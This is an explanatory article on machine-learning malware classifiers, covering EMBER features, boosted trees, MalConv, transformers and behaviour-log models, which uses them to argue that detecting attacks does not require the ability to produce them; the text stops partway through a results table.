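# Machine-learning malware classifiers: detecting attacks without being able to produce them

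## What a malware classifier is and what it is said to prove

Malware is software written to harm a system or its users, or to act on the system without their consent. A machine-learning malware classifier is a program trained on files labeled malicious or benign. Given a new file, it returns only a label or a score. Antivirus products have used such classifiers to catch malware since the 1990s. Classifiers are also used to argue that detecting attacks does not require the ability to make them, on the grounds that a classifier detects attacks but has no means of making one.

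Most of the research concerns executable files, which hold instructions for a computer to run. On Windows, most use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes as headers followed by sections of code and data. The headers record details such as the size of the code and the address where execution starts, and a table lists the functions the program uses from Windows and other libraries. A static classifier reads all this without running the file, while a dynamic classifier reads a record of what the program did when it ran.

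An antivirus product scans files and blocks those it identifies as malware. Traditionally, it uses signatures, which are byte sequences or hand-written rules that each match one known malicious program or a small family of them. Signatures seldom raise false alarms, but somebody has to find and analyse the malware before writing one, and until then the new program gets through. Learned classifiers are meant to catch malware that has no signature yet. They have not replaced signatures. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lists signatures, heuristics and machine learning among the techniques used by the roughly 70 products that VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, runs on each file it receives.

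### Training, testing and scoring

Developers train a malware classifier on files, or records of files' behaviour, each labelled malicious or benign. Software turns each sample into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers describing properties such as the file's size, the frequency of each byte value and the library functions it imports. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers keep some samples back as a test set, because a classifier that had only memorised its training files would classify those files perfectly but might fail on any others.

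A generative model, by contrast, is trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. A language model, for example, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) observed that their classifier got only one error signal for a file of about two million bytes, while a model that predicts the next word or byte gets one at nearly every step.

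Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a score into a verdict of malicious or benign. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that do. Suppose four malicious files score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and five benign ones score 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier detects three of the four malicious files (75%) and wrongly flags one of the five benign ones (20%). Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the classifier then misses the malicious file that scored 0.70, and the detection rate falls to 50%.

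The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The example has 20 pairs of one malicious and one benign file, and the malicious file scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

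A false positive rate of 20%, or even 1%, would be far too high in practice. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, counted about five previously unseen programs per machine per day on the networks of their company's customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that means about five false alarms a day for every thousand machines. The share of alarms that are real depends on how rare malware is. If one new file in a thousand is malicious and the classifier catches 95% of those, then at the same false positive rate it flags 95 malicious files and about 100 harmless ones out of 100,000, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The useful figure is therefore usually the detection rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate.

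### Early history, 1990s to 2018

The figures below are old, and so is the malware they are based on. They matter here because the argument requires at least one classifier that works, and these early ones are simple enough that we can understand how they work.

The idea is older than the papers people usually cite for it. IBM researchers built a neural network to detect boot-sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* describes it as a commercial product that reached millions of PC users. Boot-sector viruses made up only about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents.

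In 2001 Schultz, Eskin and colleagues applied machine learning to executables in general in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*. They collected 3,265 malicious and 1,001 clean programs, labelled them with a commercial virus scanner, and tested several learning methods on programs not used in training. A signature generator they built for comparison caught 33.75% of the unseen malware with no false positives. Their best detector on raw bytes caught 97.76%, but it also flagged 6.01% of clean programs as malicious, which is too many for office use.

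That detector used naive Bayes, which is essentially a table of frequencies. In the sample rules that Schultz and colleagues print, the string "windows" counts 45 to 2 towards benign and "*.COM" counts 11 to 1 towards malicious. The method multiplies the evidence from all the features and picks the more likely class. Statisticians call naive Bayes "generative" because it estimates how often each feature appears in each class, and one could draw features at random from the table. The resulting strings or bytes would almost certainly not form a working program.

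Kolter and Maloof (2004), in *Learning to detect malicious executables in the wild*, represented 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious files by the short runs of consecutive bytes they contained. They kept only the most informative of more than 255 million distinct runs. Boosted decision trees, a large set of small yes-or-no trees in which each new tree is trained mainly on the errors of the earlier ones, reached an AUC of 0.996. The extended version, *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild* (Kolter and Maloof, 2006), tested the detectors more fairly, on 291 malicious files discovered after the first collection was gathered. The trees detected 98% of them at a target false positive rate of 5%.

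Saxe and Berlin worked at a hundred times that scale, with 431,926 files. Their neural network took in 1,024 numbers per file and output one number between 0 and 1. It detected 95.2% of unseen malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which a company could tolerate. They distrusted this figure somewhat, because most "new" malware files are automatically generated variants of old ones, and a random split puts variants of the same malware in both the training and test sets. So they also trained the network only on files compiled before 31 July 2014 and tested it on later ones. Detection fell to 67.7%. The AUC barely changed (0.99964 to 0.99794), because nearly all of the area lies at false positive rates that nobody would accept. An AUC close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is usable. The loss of accuracy as new malware comes to differ from the training data is called concept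 drift.

Until 2018 researchers mostly tested on private collections, which made their results hard to compare. Copyright law stops people from sharing benign programs, and sharing live malware is dangerous. Anderson and Roth avoided both problems with EMBER, which they describe as the first large public dataset for the task. For each of 1.1 million Windows files, it supplies extracted features and an identifying hash (a digital fingerprint) instead of the file itself. Their baseline, again boosted trees, had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and took three hours to train. With the threshold at 0.871, it detected about 93% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The sampling improved this result by excluding doubtful files. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as benign only if none had. Anderson and Roth themselves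 call the dataset relatively "easy".

### The argument

The argument from malware classifiers responds to the worry that keeping dangerous material away from a language model may make the model worse at dealing with that material when a user brings it up. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the concern that a model might need to "know" the undesired content in order to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. A stronger version for computer security would be that nobody can reliably recognise an attack without being able to mount one. Malware classifiers are a counterexample to the stronger version, and two definitions help explain why. An attack artifact is anything an attack consists of or leaves behind, such as a binary, source code, a log of behaviour or a write-up. Exposure is the presence of attack artifacts, in some form,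 among the inputs a system was trained on.

1. Some trained classifiers detect malware well.
2. Those classifiers cannot produce malware.
3. So detecting malware does not require the ability to produce it.
4. The same classifiers nonetheless trained on attack artifacts.
5. So exposure to attack artifacts and the ability to produce attacks can come apart.

The word "well" in the first step need only mean "far above chance". It cannot mean "perfectly", because whether an arbitrary program is malicious is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every program. Even the weakest early results were far above chance. Saxe and Berlin's network, tested on files newer than its training data, caught 67.7% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector that flagged one file in a thousand at random would have the same false positive rate and catch 0.1% of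 the malware.

In the second step, the ability to produce attacks means being able to output a working attack that was not supplied in the input. Every classifier described above outputs only a number between 0 and 1, so the step is true of all of them. It is a rather weak claim, though, because these systems cannot write anything at all, whether malware or harmless text.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The disputed claim is universal (whatever can detect malware can produce it), so a single system that detects malware but cannot produce it disproves the claim. Step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4 in the same way. Strictly, it does not need step 1, since a hard disk full of viruses also holds many attack artifacts and cannot write new ones. The classifier is a better example than the disk because training on the artifacts gave it a skill it would otherwise lack, without giving it the ability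 to attack.

A reader could still dispute step 4. The EMBER baseline received 2,351 numbers computed from each malicious file, not the file itself, and the names of imported functions were hashed into a fixed set of slots. This limited input counts as exposure because the definition includes the words "in some form". But anyone who thinks exposure should mean reading the actual code will find the EMBER classifier a weaker example than the one Raff and colleagues trained on whole files.

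### What one example can establish

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example. The number 2 disproves the claim that all primes are odd, though it is the only even prime. Similarly, the malware classifier disproves the claim that a system able to detect attacks must also be able to produce them, but it leaves open whether other kinds of systems often, or ever, have the first ability without the second.

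Language models matter most here, and they differ from classifiers in the form of their output. A classifier cannot produce attacks because of the form of its output, whatever it has learned. A language model outputs text, which can be a working program. If a language model can recognise attacks but cannot write them, something other than the form of its output must explain the inability, and no result about classifiers will provide that explanation.

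Recognition also covers more than one skill. The classifiers above label programs as malicious or benign. Kolter and Maloof also tried the harder task of sorting malware by what it does when it runs, such as opening a backdoor or sending mass email, and the AUC dropped to about 0.9. They blamed scarce and badly labelled examples, and they may have been right. But their system was still choosing among categories that people had already defined. Explaining how an unfamiliar attack works is a different task, and so is finding the flaw in code that nobody has attacked yet. A malware classifier does neither, so its existence is no evidence that a system could do them without being able to attack.

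### The question about filtered training data

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material from that text beforehand, and Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers already do some of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology relevant to weapons. Its full pipeline keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, sends the rest to a small text classifier, and drops those that score above a threshold. The filter therefore relies on a trained classifier that detects dangerous material and cannot write any. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in, filtered single tokens in two ways. One method replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, and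 the other, loss masking, lets the model read the token in training without training it to predict the token. Neither team filtered material about cyberattacks, but if they had, the placeholder would remove attack artifacts from the model's inputs, while loss masking would leave them there and remove only the practice in producing them. The malware classifier shows that a system can be exposed to attacks without being able to produce them, which raises the question of whether a filter takes away a language model's exposure, its ability, or both.

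## Classifiers that read a file without running it

A static classifier can stop a malicious program before it runs. Most static classifiers work from a feature vector instead of the file itself. The detector in EMBER2024, a recent benchmark by Joyce and colleagues, is one example, and it is simple enough to follow from file to score.

### From a file to 2,568 numbers

Joyce and colleagues print the record of an invented 8,782,336-byte Windows program. A few of the record's figures contradict each other, but it still shows the steps. An open-source parser called pefile splits the program into its headers and sections and notes anything malformed. Separate code counts bytes and searches for text without using the file's structure.

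The simplest feature is the byte histogram, which records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file. In the invented program, the value 0 occurs 67,647 times and the value 1 42,400 times. Software then divides each count by the total so that files of different sizes can be compared.

Entropy measures how evenly the byte values in a file are spread. If p is the share of the file that one byte value takes up, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all 256 values. It ranges from 0, for a file that repeats a single byte, to 8, for a file in which all 256 values are equally common. Ordinary compiled programs fall in between. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) found that the benign programs in its collection peaked between about 5.8 and 6.3. Compression and encryption raise entropy towards 8. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their programs to hide the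 contents, a practice known as packing, but plenty of harmless software does the same to save space.

A single entropy value for a whole file does not show where the disorder is. The original EMBER code by Anderson and Roth therefore slides a 2,048-byte window along the file in steps of 1,024 bytes. It computes the entropy of each window and counts how often different byte values occur at each entropy level. The counts form a 16-by-16 grid, which adds 256 numbers.

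The headers supply the most varied information. The invented program has 12 sections. Its code section takes up 115,200 bytes, or 1.3% of the file, and has an entropy of 6.29. Another 6.9 million bytes, with an entropy of 7.998, follow the last section. Both an installer containing compressed files and malware carrying a second, hidden program can look like this. The import table lists CloseHandle and CopyFileW from one Windows library and SHFileOperationW, which can copy, move or delete files, from another.

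EMBER2024 also searches the file for 76 strings or patterns. Earlier versions looked for only four things: file paths, web addresses, registry keys and signs of an embedded program. The invented program has one match for a Bitcoin wallet, 11 for "connect" and 31 for "crypt". Other features describe the file's Authenticode signature, which identifies the publisher of a Windows program. They record how many certificates the file has, whether the signer issued its own certificate, and the time between the compilation and signing dates. Another 88 numbers record the parser's errors and warnings, which are informative because packed or altered files often fail to parse cleanly.

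All of this becomes a vector of 2,568 numbers in a fixed order. Files that are not Windows programs lack the Windows headers, so only the first 696 numbers apply to them and the rest are zero. Even for a Windows program, the vector contains very little information about what the code does. The machine instructions contribute to the byte statistics, but no entry records their order.

### The hashing trick

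Function names are hard to fit into a fixed-length vector because nobody knows in advance which names a new file will contain. EMBER handles this with the hashing trick. A hash function turns each name into a number, always the same number for the same name, and that number determines which of a fixed set of slots the name belongs to. The vector holds the count for each slot.

Suppose there are only five slots, numbered 0 to 4, and the hash is the remainder when the number of letters in the name is divided by five.

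| Function name | Letters | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| CloseHandle | 11 | 1 |
| CopyFileW | 9 | 4 |
| SHFileOperationW | 16 | 1 |
| GetTickCount | 12 | 2 |

The invented program imports the first three functions, so its vector is (0, 2, 0, 0, 1). The second number is 2 because CloseHandle and SHFileOperationW share a slot. A program that imports only CloseHandle and CopyFileW therefore has the same vector, (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), as one that imports only SHFileOperationW and CopyFileW. Only the second program imports the function that can delete files, but a classifier given only these five numbers cannot distinguish the two programs.

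Real hash functions scatter names as if at random, and real vectors have more slots. Anderson and Roth used 256 slots for library names and 1,024 for individual functions, so any two functions have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing a slot. A program that imports 100 functions has 4,950 pairs of names, so on average about five pairs will collide. These collisions usually do little harm because the classifier also uses many other numbers. Hashing keeps the vector at a fixed length, avoids the need to maintain a dictionary of names, and assigns a slot even to functions that did not exist during training.

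### Boosted decision trees

The benchmark detector uses boosted decision trees, as Kolter and Maloof's detector and the original EMBER baseline did. Each tree asks yes-or-no questions about the feature vector, such as whether the file's entropy is above 7.2, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting builds the trees one at a time and adds up their numbers:

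1. Give every training file a running total of 0.
2. Turn each total s into a probability of malice, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). A total of 0 gives 0.5.
3. Compute each file's error, which is its label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) minus p.
4. Grow a tree that groups together files with similar errors.
5. Set the value of each leaf to the sum of its files' errors divided by the sum of their p(1 − p), and add that value to their totals.
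6. Go back to step 2 and grow the next tree.

In an example with six files, three malicious and three benign, each tree tests one feature. The two available features are whether the file has a signature and whether it contains a debug path left over from the programmer's machine.

| File | Label | Signature | Debug path | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | malicious | no | no | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
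| D | benign | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| E | benign | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| F | benign | no | yes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The first tree splits the files by whether they are signed. Among the four unsigned files, the errors are +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, which sum to 1. Each p(1 − p) is 0.25, and these also sum to 1, so the leaf's value is 1/1 = 1 and the files' probability rises to 0.73. The two signed files get a leaf value of −2 and a probability of 0.12. File F is harmless but unsigned, so its error is now −0.73, by far the largest. The second tree therefore splits on the debug path, which lowers F's probability to 0.14. File D gets slightly worse, rising from 0.12 to 0.27, but all six files are now classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

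Developers multiply each leaf value by a small constant so that no single tree dominates. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a widely used implementation, for 500 rounds, with 64 leaves per tree and at least 100 training files in each leaf. The minimum of 100 stops a tree from making a leaf for one odd file. To score a new file, the software runs its vector through all 500 trees, adds up the leaf values and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The detector holds at most 32,000 leaf values, plus the questions that lead to them. Joyce and colleagues took the settings from an earlier benchmark without tuning them, and meant the detector as a baseline for others to beat.

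### How the benchmark tests the detector

EMBER2024 covers 3,238,315 files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Joyce and colleagues took 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, half malicious and half benign. The first 52 weeks form the training set of 2,626,000 files and the last 12 form the test set of 606,000, so every file in the test set is newer than every training file. The remaining 6,315 files are in neither set. They are malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first.

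When removing near-duplicates, Joyce and colleagues compared each file only with others from the same week. A slightly altered copy of a file from week 40 could still appear in the test set in week 55, so some of the test may be easier than one would expect from the dates.

On the test set, the detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper gives two values for the area under the ROC curve, 0.9949 in its text and 0.9969 in its results table and later discussion. The difference hardly matters here, since both values indicate a nearly perfect ranking.

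The results differ between file formats. The table gives the AUC of a detector trained on all six formats and of separate detectors each trained on one format.

| Format | Files per week | Trained on all formats | Trained on this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 30,000 | 0.9981 | 0.9984 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 10,000 | 0.9983 | 0.9989 |
| Windows, .NET | 5,000 | 0.9968 | 0.9980 |
| Android (APK) | 4,000 | 0.9726 | 0.9868 |
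| PDF | 1,000 | 0.9878 | 0.9912 |
| Linux (ELF) | 500 | 0.9887 | 0.9933 |

Windows programs make up almost nine-tenths of the files, so the overall figures mostly describe Windows. Android malware is the hardest to rank. But the Linux and PDF detectors score above 0.99 with only 696 usable numbers per file, which come from counting bytes and searching for strings rather than from parsing the format.

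Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features resist concept drift over a few weeks. The high AUC on later files supports this, although a high AUC is relatively easy to achieve. The detector did worse on malware families absent from its training data and on files that had evaded every antivirus product.

### How many alarms would be right

Half the files in the test set are malicious, a much larger share than on an office network. Suppose the detector scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches about 945 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign files, which is 9,990. Of the 10,935 alarms, about 9% are for malicious files.

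On the balanced test set, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. If t is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and m is the share of files that are malicious, then the share of alarms that are correct is mt / (mt + (1 − m)f). When m is one in a thousand, f has to be just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

Lowering the false positive rate reduces detections, but sometimes only slightly. On the easier 2018 data, the detection rate of Anderson and Roth's detector fell from about 98% to 93% when they lowered the false positive limit from 1% to 0.1%. The EMBER2024 detector's 94.48% detection rate is more than enough to show that a classifier can detect attacks without being able to produce them, but it doesn't justify letting the detector delete files unsupervised.

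### Features beyond the headers

The benchmark tests a detector on files gathered in the same way as its training files. In *PE32 Malware Detection Using Features from Static Disassembly*, Sood, Leffel and Lim (2026) also tested detection on a different collection. They trained boosted trees on 32-bit Windows programs from the 2018 version of EMBER, then tested the trees on later EMBER files and on 50,000 programs gathered from VirusTotal since September 2023.

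With features from parsing alone, the AUC was 0.990 on EMBER and 0.937 on the VirusTotal files. Sood and colleagues then added features from disassembly, which translates machine code back into readable instructions. These features include how the parts of the program call one another and how much of the code section the disassembler could decode. The AUC rose only slightly on EMBER, to 0.993, but it rose to 0.972 on the VirusTotal files. A third group of features came from rules that match known capabilities, such as network access or encryption. Adding these to the parsing features alone lowered the VirusTotal AUC slightly, to 0.929, but using all three groups raised it to 0.978.

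A benchmark on which two detectors both score near the maximum can therefore hide a real difference between them. The VirusTotal collection differs from EMBER in both age and composition (about 90% of it is malicious), so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop is due to drift. But it suggests that information from the code itself carries over to new collections better than header fields do.

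### MalConv and raw bytes

All the detectors above depend on people deciding what to measure. In 2017 Raff and colleagues tried to do without that. Their network, MalConv, takes the bytes of a program and works out for itself which patterns to look for. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, give its dimensions:

1. MalConv reads up to 2 MB, about two million bytes. It pads shorter files with a special symbol and cuts off the end of longer ones.
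2. It replaces each byte with eight numbers, known as an embedding, which it learns during training.
3. It divides the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap. A full-length input has about 4,200 of them.
4. It applies 128 filters to each window. A filter is a learned pattern, and its output is high when the window matches the pattern.
5. For each filter it keeps only the highest output from anywhere in the file. This step, called max-pooling, leaves 128 numbers.
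6. A final layer combines the 128 numbers into one score.

The embedding is needed because byte values are not quantities. The byte 77 may be the letter M, part of an instruction or a dot in an icon, and it is no more like 78 than like 200. Feeding bytes to the network as ordinary numbers would wrongly treat numerically close values as similar.

Max-pooling lets MalConv detect a pattern wherever it appears, which is useful because a programmer can rearrange most of a Windows file without changing what it does. If a filter gives 0.1, 0.0, 2.3 and 0.4 on four windows, MalConv keeps only the 2.3 and discards its position. Averaging would give 0.7, and over thousands of windows a single strong match would almost vanish. That would be a problem when an attacker has inserted a little malicious code into a large, otherwise harmless program. Raff and colleagues also tried training on separate chunks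 of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Those networks reached up to 95% accuracy in training, but often only 65% to 80% on new data. Most chunks of a malicious file contain nothing malicious, so a network trained to label them all malicious ends up memorising them.

Published counts of MalConv's adjustable parameters disagree. Raff and colleagues give 134,632, while Anderson and Roth, who rebuilt it, report roughly a million. The larger figure fits the design better. Each filter covers 500 bytes, with eight numbers representing each byte, so it has 4,000 weights. The network is "gated", meaning every filter has a partner that controls how much of its output gets through. Including these partners, the 256 filters have 1,024,000 weights, before counting the rest of the network.

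Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 files and then on about two million, which took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors. They tested it on files from an antivirus company, which had also supplied the training data, and on files from public sources. On the public files, the larger training set raised MalConv's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.0%, with malicious and benign files counting equally. On the same files, the accuracy of a detector based on short runs of bytes, the method Kolter and Maloof had used, fell from 87.0% to 82.6% when it had more training data.

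MalConv detected slightly less malware than Anderson and Roth's boosted trees, though, which used hand-made features. They trained MalConv on the programs used to build their 2018 dataset and tested both models on the same files. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MalConv detected 92.2% of the malware and the trees detected 93.0%. MalConv also took ten days to train on two graphics processors, while the trees took less than a day on a laptop, most of it spent preparing the feature vectors.

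Raff and colleagues also checked which windows influenced MalConv's scores on 224 files. About 60% of the influential windows were in the headers, but some were in the sections that hold executable code, so the network made some use of the code itself.

### Byte-level models since MalConv

MalConv2, a 2021 successor to MalConv, can read whole files of any size. *Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how it does this. Max-pooling keeps only the highest-scoring windows of a file, so training adjusts the network only for those windows and can discard the rest. This cut memory use by a factor of up to 116 and let the network read programs of more than 100 million bytes. MalConv2 also added a way for distant parts of a file to influence each other. *Malformer* reports that accuracy on the 2018 EMBER data rose from 91.27% to 93.29%.

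Most recent work uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer relates each position in its input to every other position, so it can in principle connect a header at the start of a file to code near the end. This takes a lot of computation for long inputs. *Binary BPE* (2025) points out that a modest program of 100 KB becomes 100,000 tokens if each byte is a token, which gives ten billion pairs to compare. It instead merges byte sequences that often occur together into single tokens, as language models do with letters. *Binary-30K* (2025) supplies a collection of programs already converted in this way, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that cover 3.37 bytes each on average. At that average, the 100 KB program shrinks to about 30,000 tokens, and the number of pairs falls by a factor of about 11. The median Windows program in the collection is still 49,823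 tokens long.

Eljamal and Hendawi's classifier reads only the beginning of each file. They started from ByteFormer, a transformer trained on the bytes of image files, and trained it further on Windows programs. Its first layer condenses the byte sequence, and the transformer layers compare positions within limited windows and merge neighbouring ones. They tested it on 30,233 files against two MalConv-type networks, giving all three models the first 50,000 bytes of each file.

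| Network | Accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.35% | 1.94% | 1.42% | 0.9961 |
| AvastNet | 97.98% | 2.46% | 1.69% | 0.9968 |
| MalConv | 95.71% | 3.56% | 4.84% | 0.9914 |

The transformer improves only slightly on AvastNet, a 2018 design, and has a lower AUC. In another table, Eljamal and Hendawi give a different figure for the transformer at the same input length, 98.13%. They do not describe splitting the data by date, so their test may be easier than EMBER2024's. The transformer's false positive rate of 1.94% is also high. If one file in a thousand were malicious, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

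The study's most useful finding concerns files with an entropy above 7, most of them packed or encrypted. The transformer missed only 0.08% of the malware in this group but flagged 14.24% of the benign files. Its accuracy was still 99.06% because few of the files were benign, about 300 out of 5,011 judging by the published rates. The transformer had evidently learned that scrambled contents usually mean malware, which was true in this collection but would cause many false alarms on a computer full of compressed installers.

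Howard and colleagues built Malformer, a detector that combines several views of each program: disassembled text, a graph of how the code branches, a picture in which bytes become pixels, and sound. It reached 98.3% accuracy on 201,549 files, at least 4.6 percentage points above the one- and two-view detectors they compared it with. But Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer did about as well using only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. Their collection also has exactly 201,549 files, so it is very probably the same one, though the two teams may have divided it differently. Still, the extra views look less necessary than Malformer's own comparison suggests. Raff and colleagues had already objected to the pictures in 2017, because folding a file into rows puts unrelated bytes next to each other.

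*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) gives the model text instead of bytes. It turns the output of static analysis tools into a plain-text description with one fact per line, leaving out file names, hashes and antivirus results so that the model cannot look up the answer. The median description was 6,660 tokens long, and the model reached an AUC of 0.9954 on 782 validation files. That is in the same range as the boosted trees, but the test used different files and far fewer of them.

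None of these designs overcomes packing, in which a program arrives compressed or encrypted and its real code appears only in memory, after a small unpacking routine has run. Sood and colleagues point out that a static disassembler can recover the unpacking routine but not the code it releases, and they plan to record programs as they run to capture that code.

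## Classifiers that watch a program run

A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything else, so running it under observation can produce a record of what it does even if the file on disk reveals almost nothing. Dynamic classifiers work from such records. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), a signature check takes hundredths of a second per file, a static classifier takes fractions of a second, and dynamic analysis takes several seconds or more. Antivirus companies reveal little about how their products work, but they appear to save dynamic analysis for files that the faster methods cannot clearly classify.

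### Sandboxes and emulators

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, on which analysts can run a suspicious program without endangering other machines. It runs a real copy of Windows with monitoring software added. An emulator instead carries out the program's instructions in software and imitates Windows' responses. This is quicker, but a program may crash if it needs a Windows feature that the emulator's developers did not imitate. Ponte and colleagues used Speakeasy, an emulator written in Python. From about 100,000 training files they obtained 78,084 successful reports, of which only 67,611 were distinct. Some of the duplicates came from variants of the same malware, others from the emulator's limitations.

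Ordinary programs rely on Windows to open files and use the network. They do this through API calls, which are calls to functions in Windows libraries. The libraries pass many of these requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, as system calls. A behaviour record lists the calls in order, often with their arguments (the values the program supplied, such as a file name) and results. It may also list files the program created or deleted, network connections it made, other programs it started, and changes it made to the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings.

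Each record covers only one run, and sandboxes stop programs after a set time to limit costs. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) notes that a short run may miss behaviour that occurs only under specific conditions. Some malware also looks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

### From a log to numbers

This log comes from an invented, harmless note-taking program.

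| Step | Call | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CreateFile | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 2 | ReadFile | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 3 | WriteFile | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 4 | ReadFile | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 5 | WriteFile | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 6 | CloseHandle | C:\Users\ana\notes.txt |
| 7 | RegSetValueEx | Software\NoteApp\LastOpened |
| 8 | connect | 203.0.113.7, port 443 |

A simple way to turn the log into a feature vector is to count short sequences of calls. A window two calls wide covers steps 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on, so the eight calls give seven pairs. ReadFile followed by WriteFile occurs twice, and five other pairs occur once each. The vector has one slot for every pair in the training data, and the slots for pairs that don't occur in this log are zero.

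Wider windows preserve more of the order of calls but produce many rare combinations. *Malware Detection based on API calls* (2025) recorded 59 distinct calls, which could form 3,481 pairs and 205,379 triples. Of these, 2,540 pairs and 5,483 triples occurred. Counting single calls worked about as well as counting pairs, and the model based on triples was less reliable.

Call counts also omit the calls' arguments. Ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment, alternates between reading and writing files too, so its counts could resemble those of the note-taking program. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) argues that flat vectors lose the relations between the things in a record, and uses graphs instead. A graph can show which process wrote to which file.

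Another option is to treat the log as text and split it into tokens. Software first replaces details that vary from one machine to another. Step 5 might become "writefile DRIVE\users\USER\notes.txt" and step 8 "connect PUBLIC-IP 443". Splitting at the spaces gives five tokens, which the software looks up in a numbered vocabulary. If the file path is too rare to have its own entry, it gets the number reserved for unknown tokens, say 1, and the two steps might become 12, 1, 57, 8, 91. Byte pair encoding instead breaks a rare path into common fragments, which keeps some of the information in it.

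### MtNet, an early large model

*MtNet* (Huang and Stokes, 2016) used records of 6.5 million files from Microsoft, 2.85 million of them malicious. A modified antivirus engine briefly emulated each file. Windows often offers several functions for the same job, so *MtNet* grouped function calls into 114 types of event. For instance, three different functions for creating a file counted as the same event.

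MtNet's features recorded whether a file had produced a given event with a given argument, or a given sequence of three events, but not how often, since an attacker could easily change the count. Other features came from text that appeared in memory during emulation, much of which a packed program had just unpacked. From millions of possible features, Huang and Stokes kept the 50,000 most informative, compressed them to 4,000 numbers, and fed these to a neural network. The network simultaneously learned to label files as malicious or benign and to sort them into 100 classes, most of them malware families.

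The best version misclassified 0.358% of two million test files, or about 7,200. A version with one hidden layer instead of two made only about 160 more errors. But Huang and Stokes split the files at random instead of by date and analysed them all with the same version of the engine. They expected worse results in everyday use.

### Nebula, step by step

Nebula is a transformer that reads behaviour reports. It is small by current standards, with 5.6 million adjustable parameters. Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Nebula*, describe the following steps:

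1. Software keeps the API calls with their arguments and results, the file operations, the network connections and the registry accesses, and discards the rest of the report.
2. It replaces hashes, internet addresses, user names and similar details with placeholders.
3. It splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and keeps only the first 512 tokens.
4. The network replaces each token with a learned list of numbers and adds numbers that encode its position.
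5. Two transformer layers combine information from different tokens. For each token, a layer calculates how relevant the others are, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. With relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0, the token that scored 2 would get 79% of the weight.
6. A small final network turns the result into a score.

Nebula divides its 512 tokens into eight blocks of 64 and compares tokens only within a block. This takes 32,768 comparisons per layer, instead of the 262,144 needed to compare all the tokens with one another.

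Trizna and colleagues trained Nebula to match each file's label, malicious or benign. Nebula uses only a transformer's encoder layers, which process an input, and omits the decoder layers that generative models use to write text. The training data were Speakeasy reports of about 99,000 files collected in January 2022. The test set contained 10,000 benign and 17,500 malicious files from April 2022.

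They compared it with three earlier networks. Neurlux reads the whole report, Quo Vadis reads only the names of API calls, and a gated convolutional network reads API calls through hand-designed features. All were trained for five minutes per run on one graphics processor.

| Network | Malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula, tokens split at spaces | 57.0% | 0.966 |
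| Nebula, byte pair encoding | 52.1% | 0.966 |
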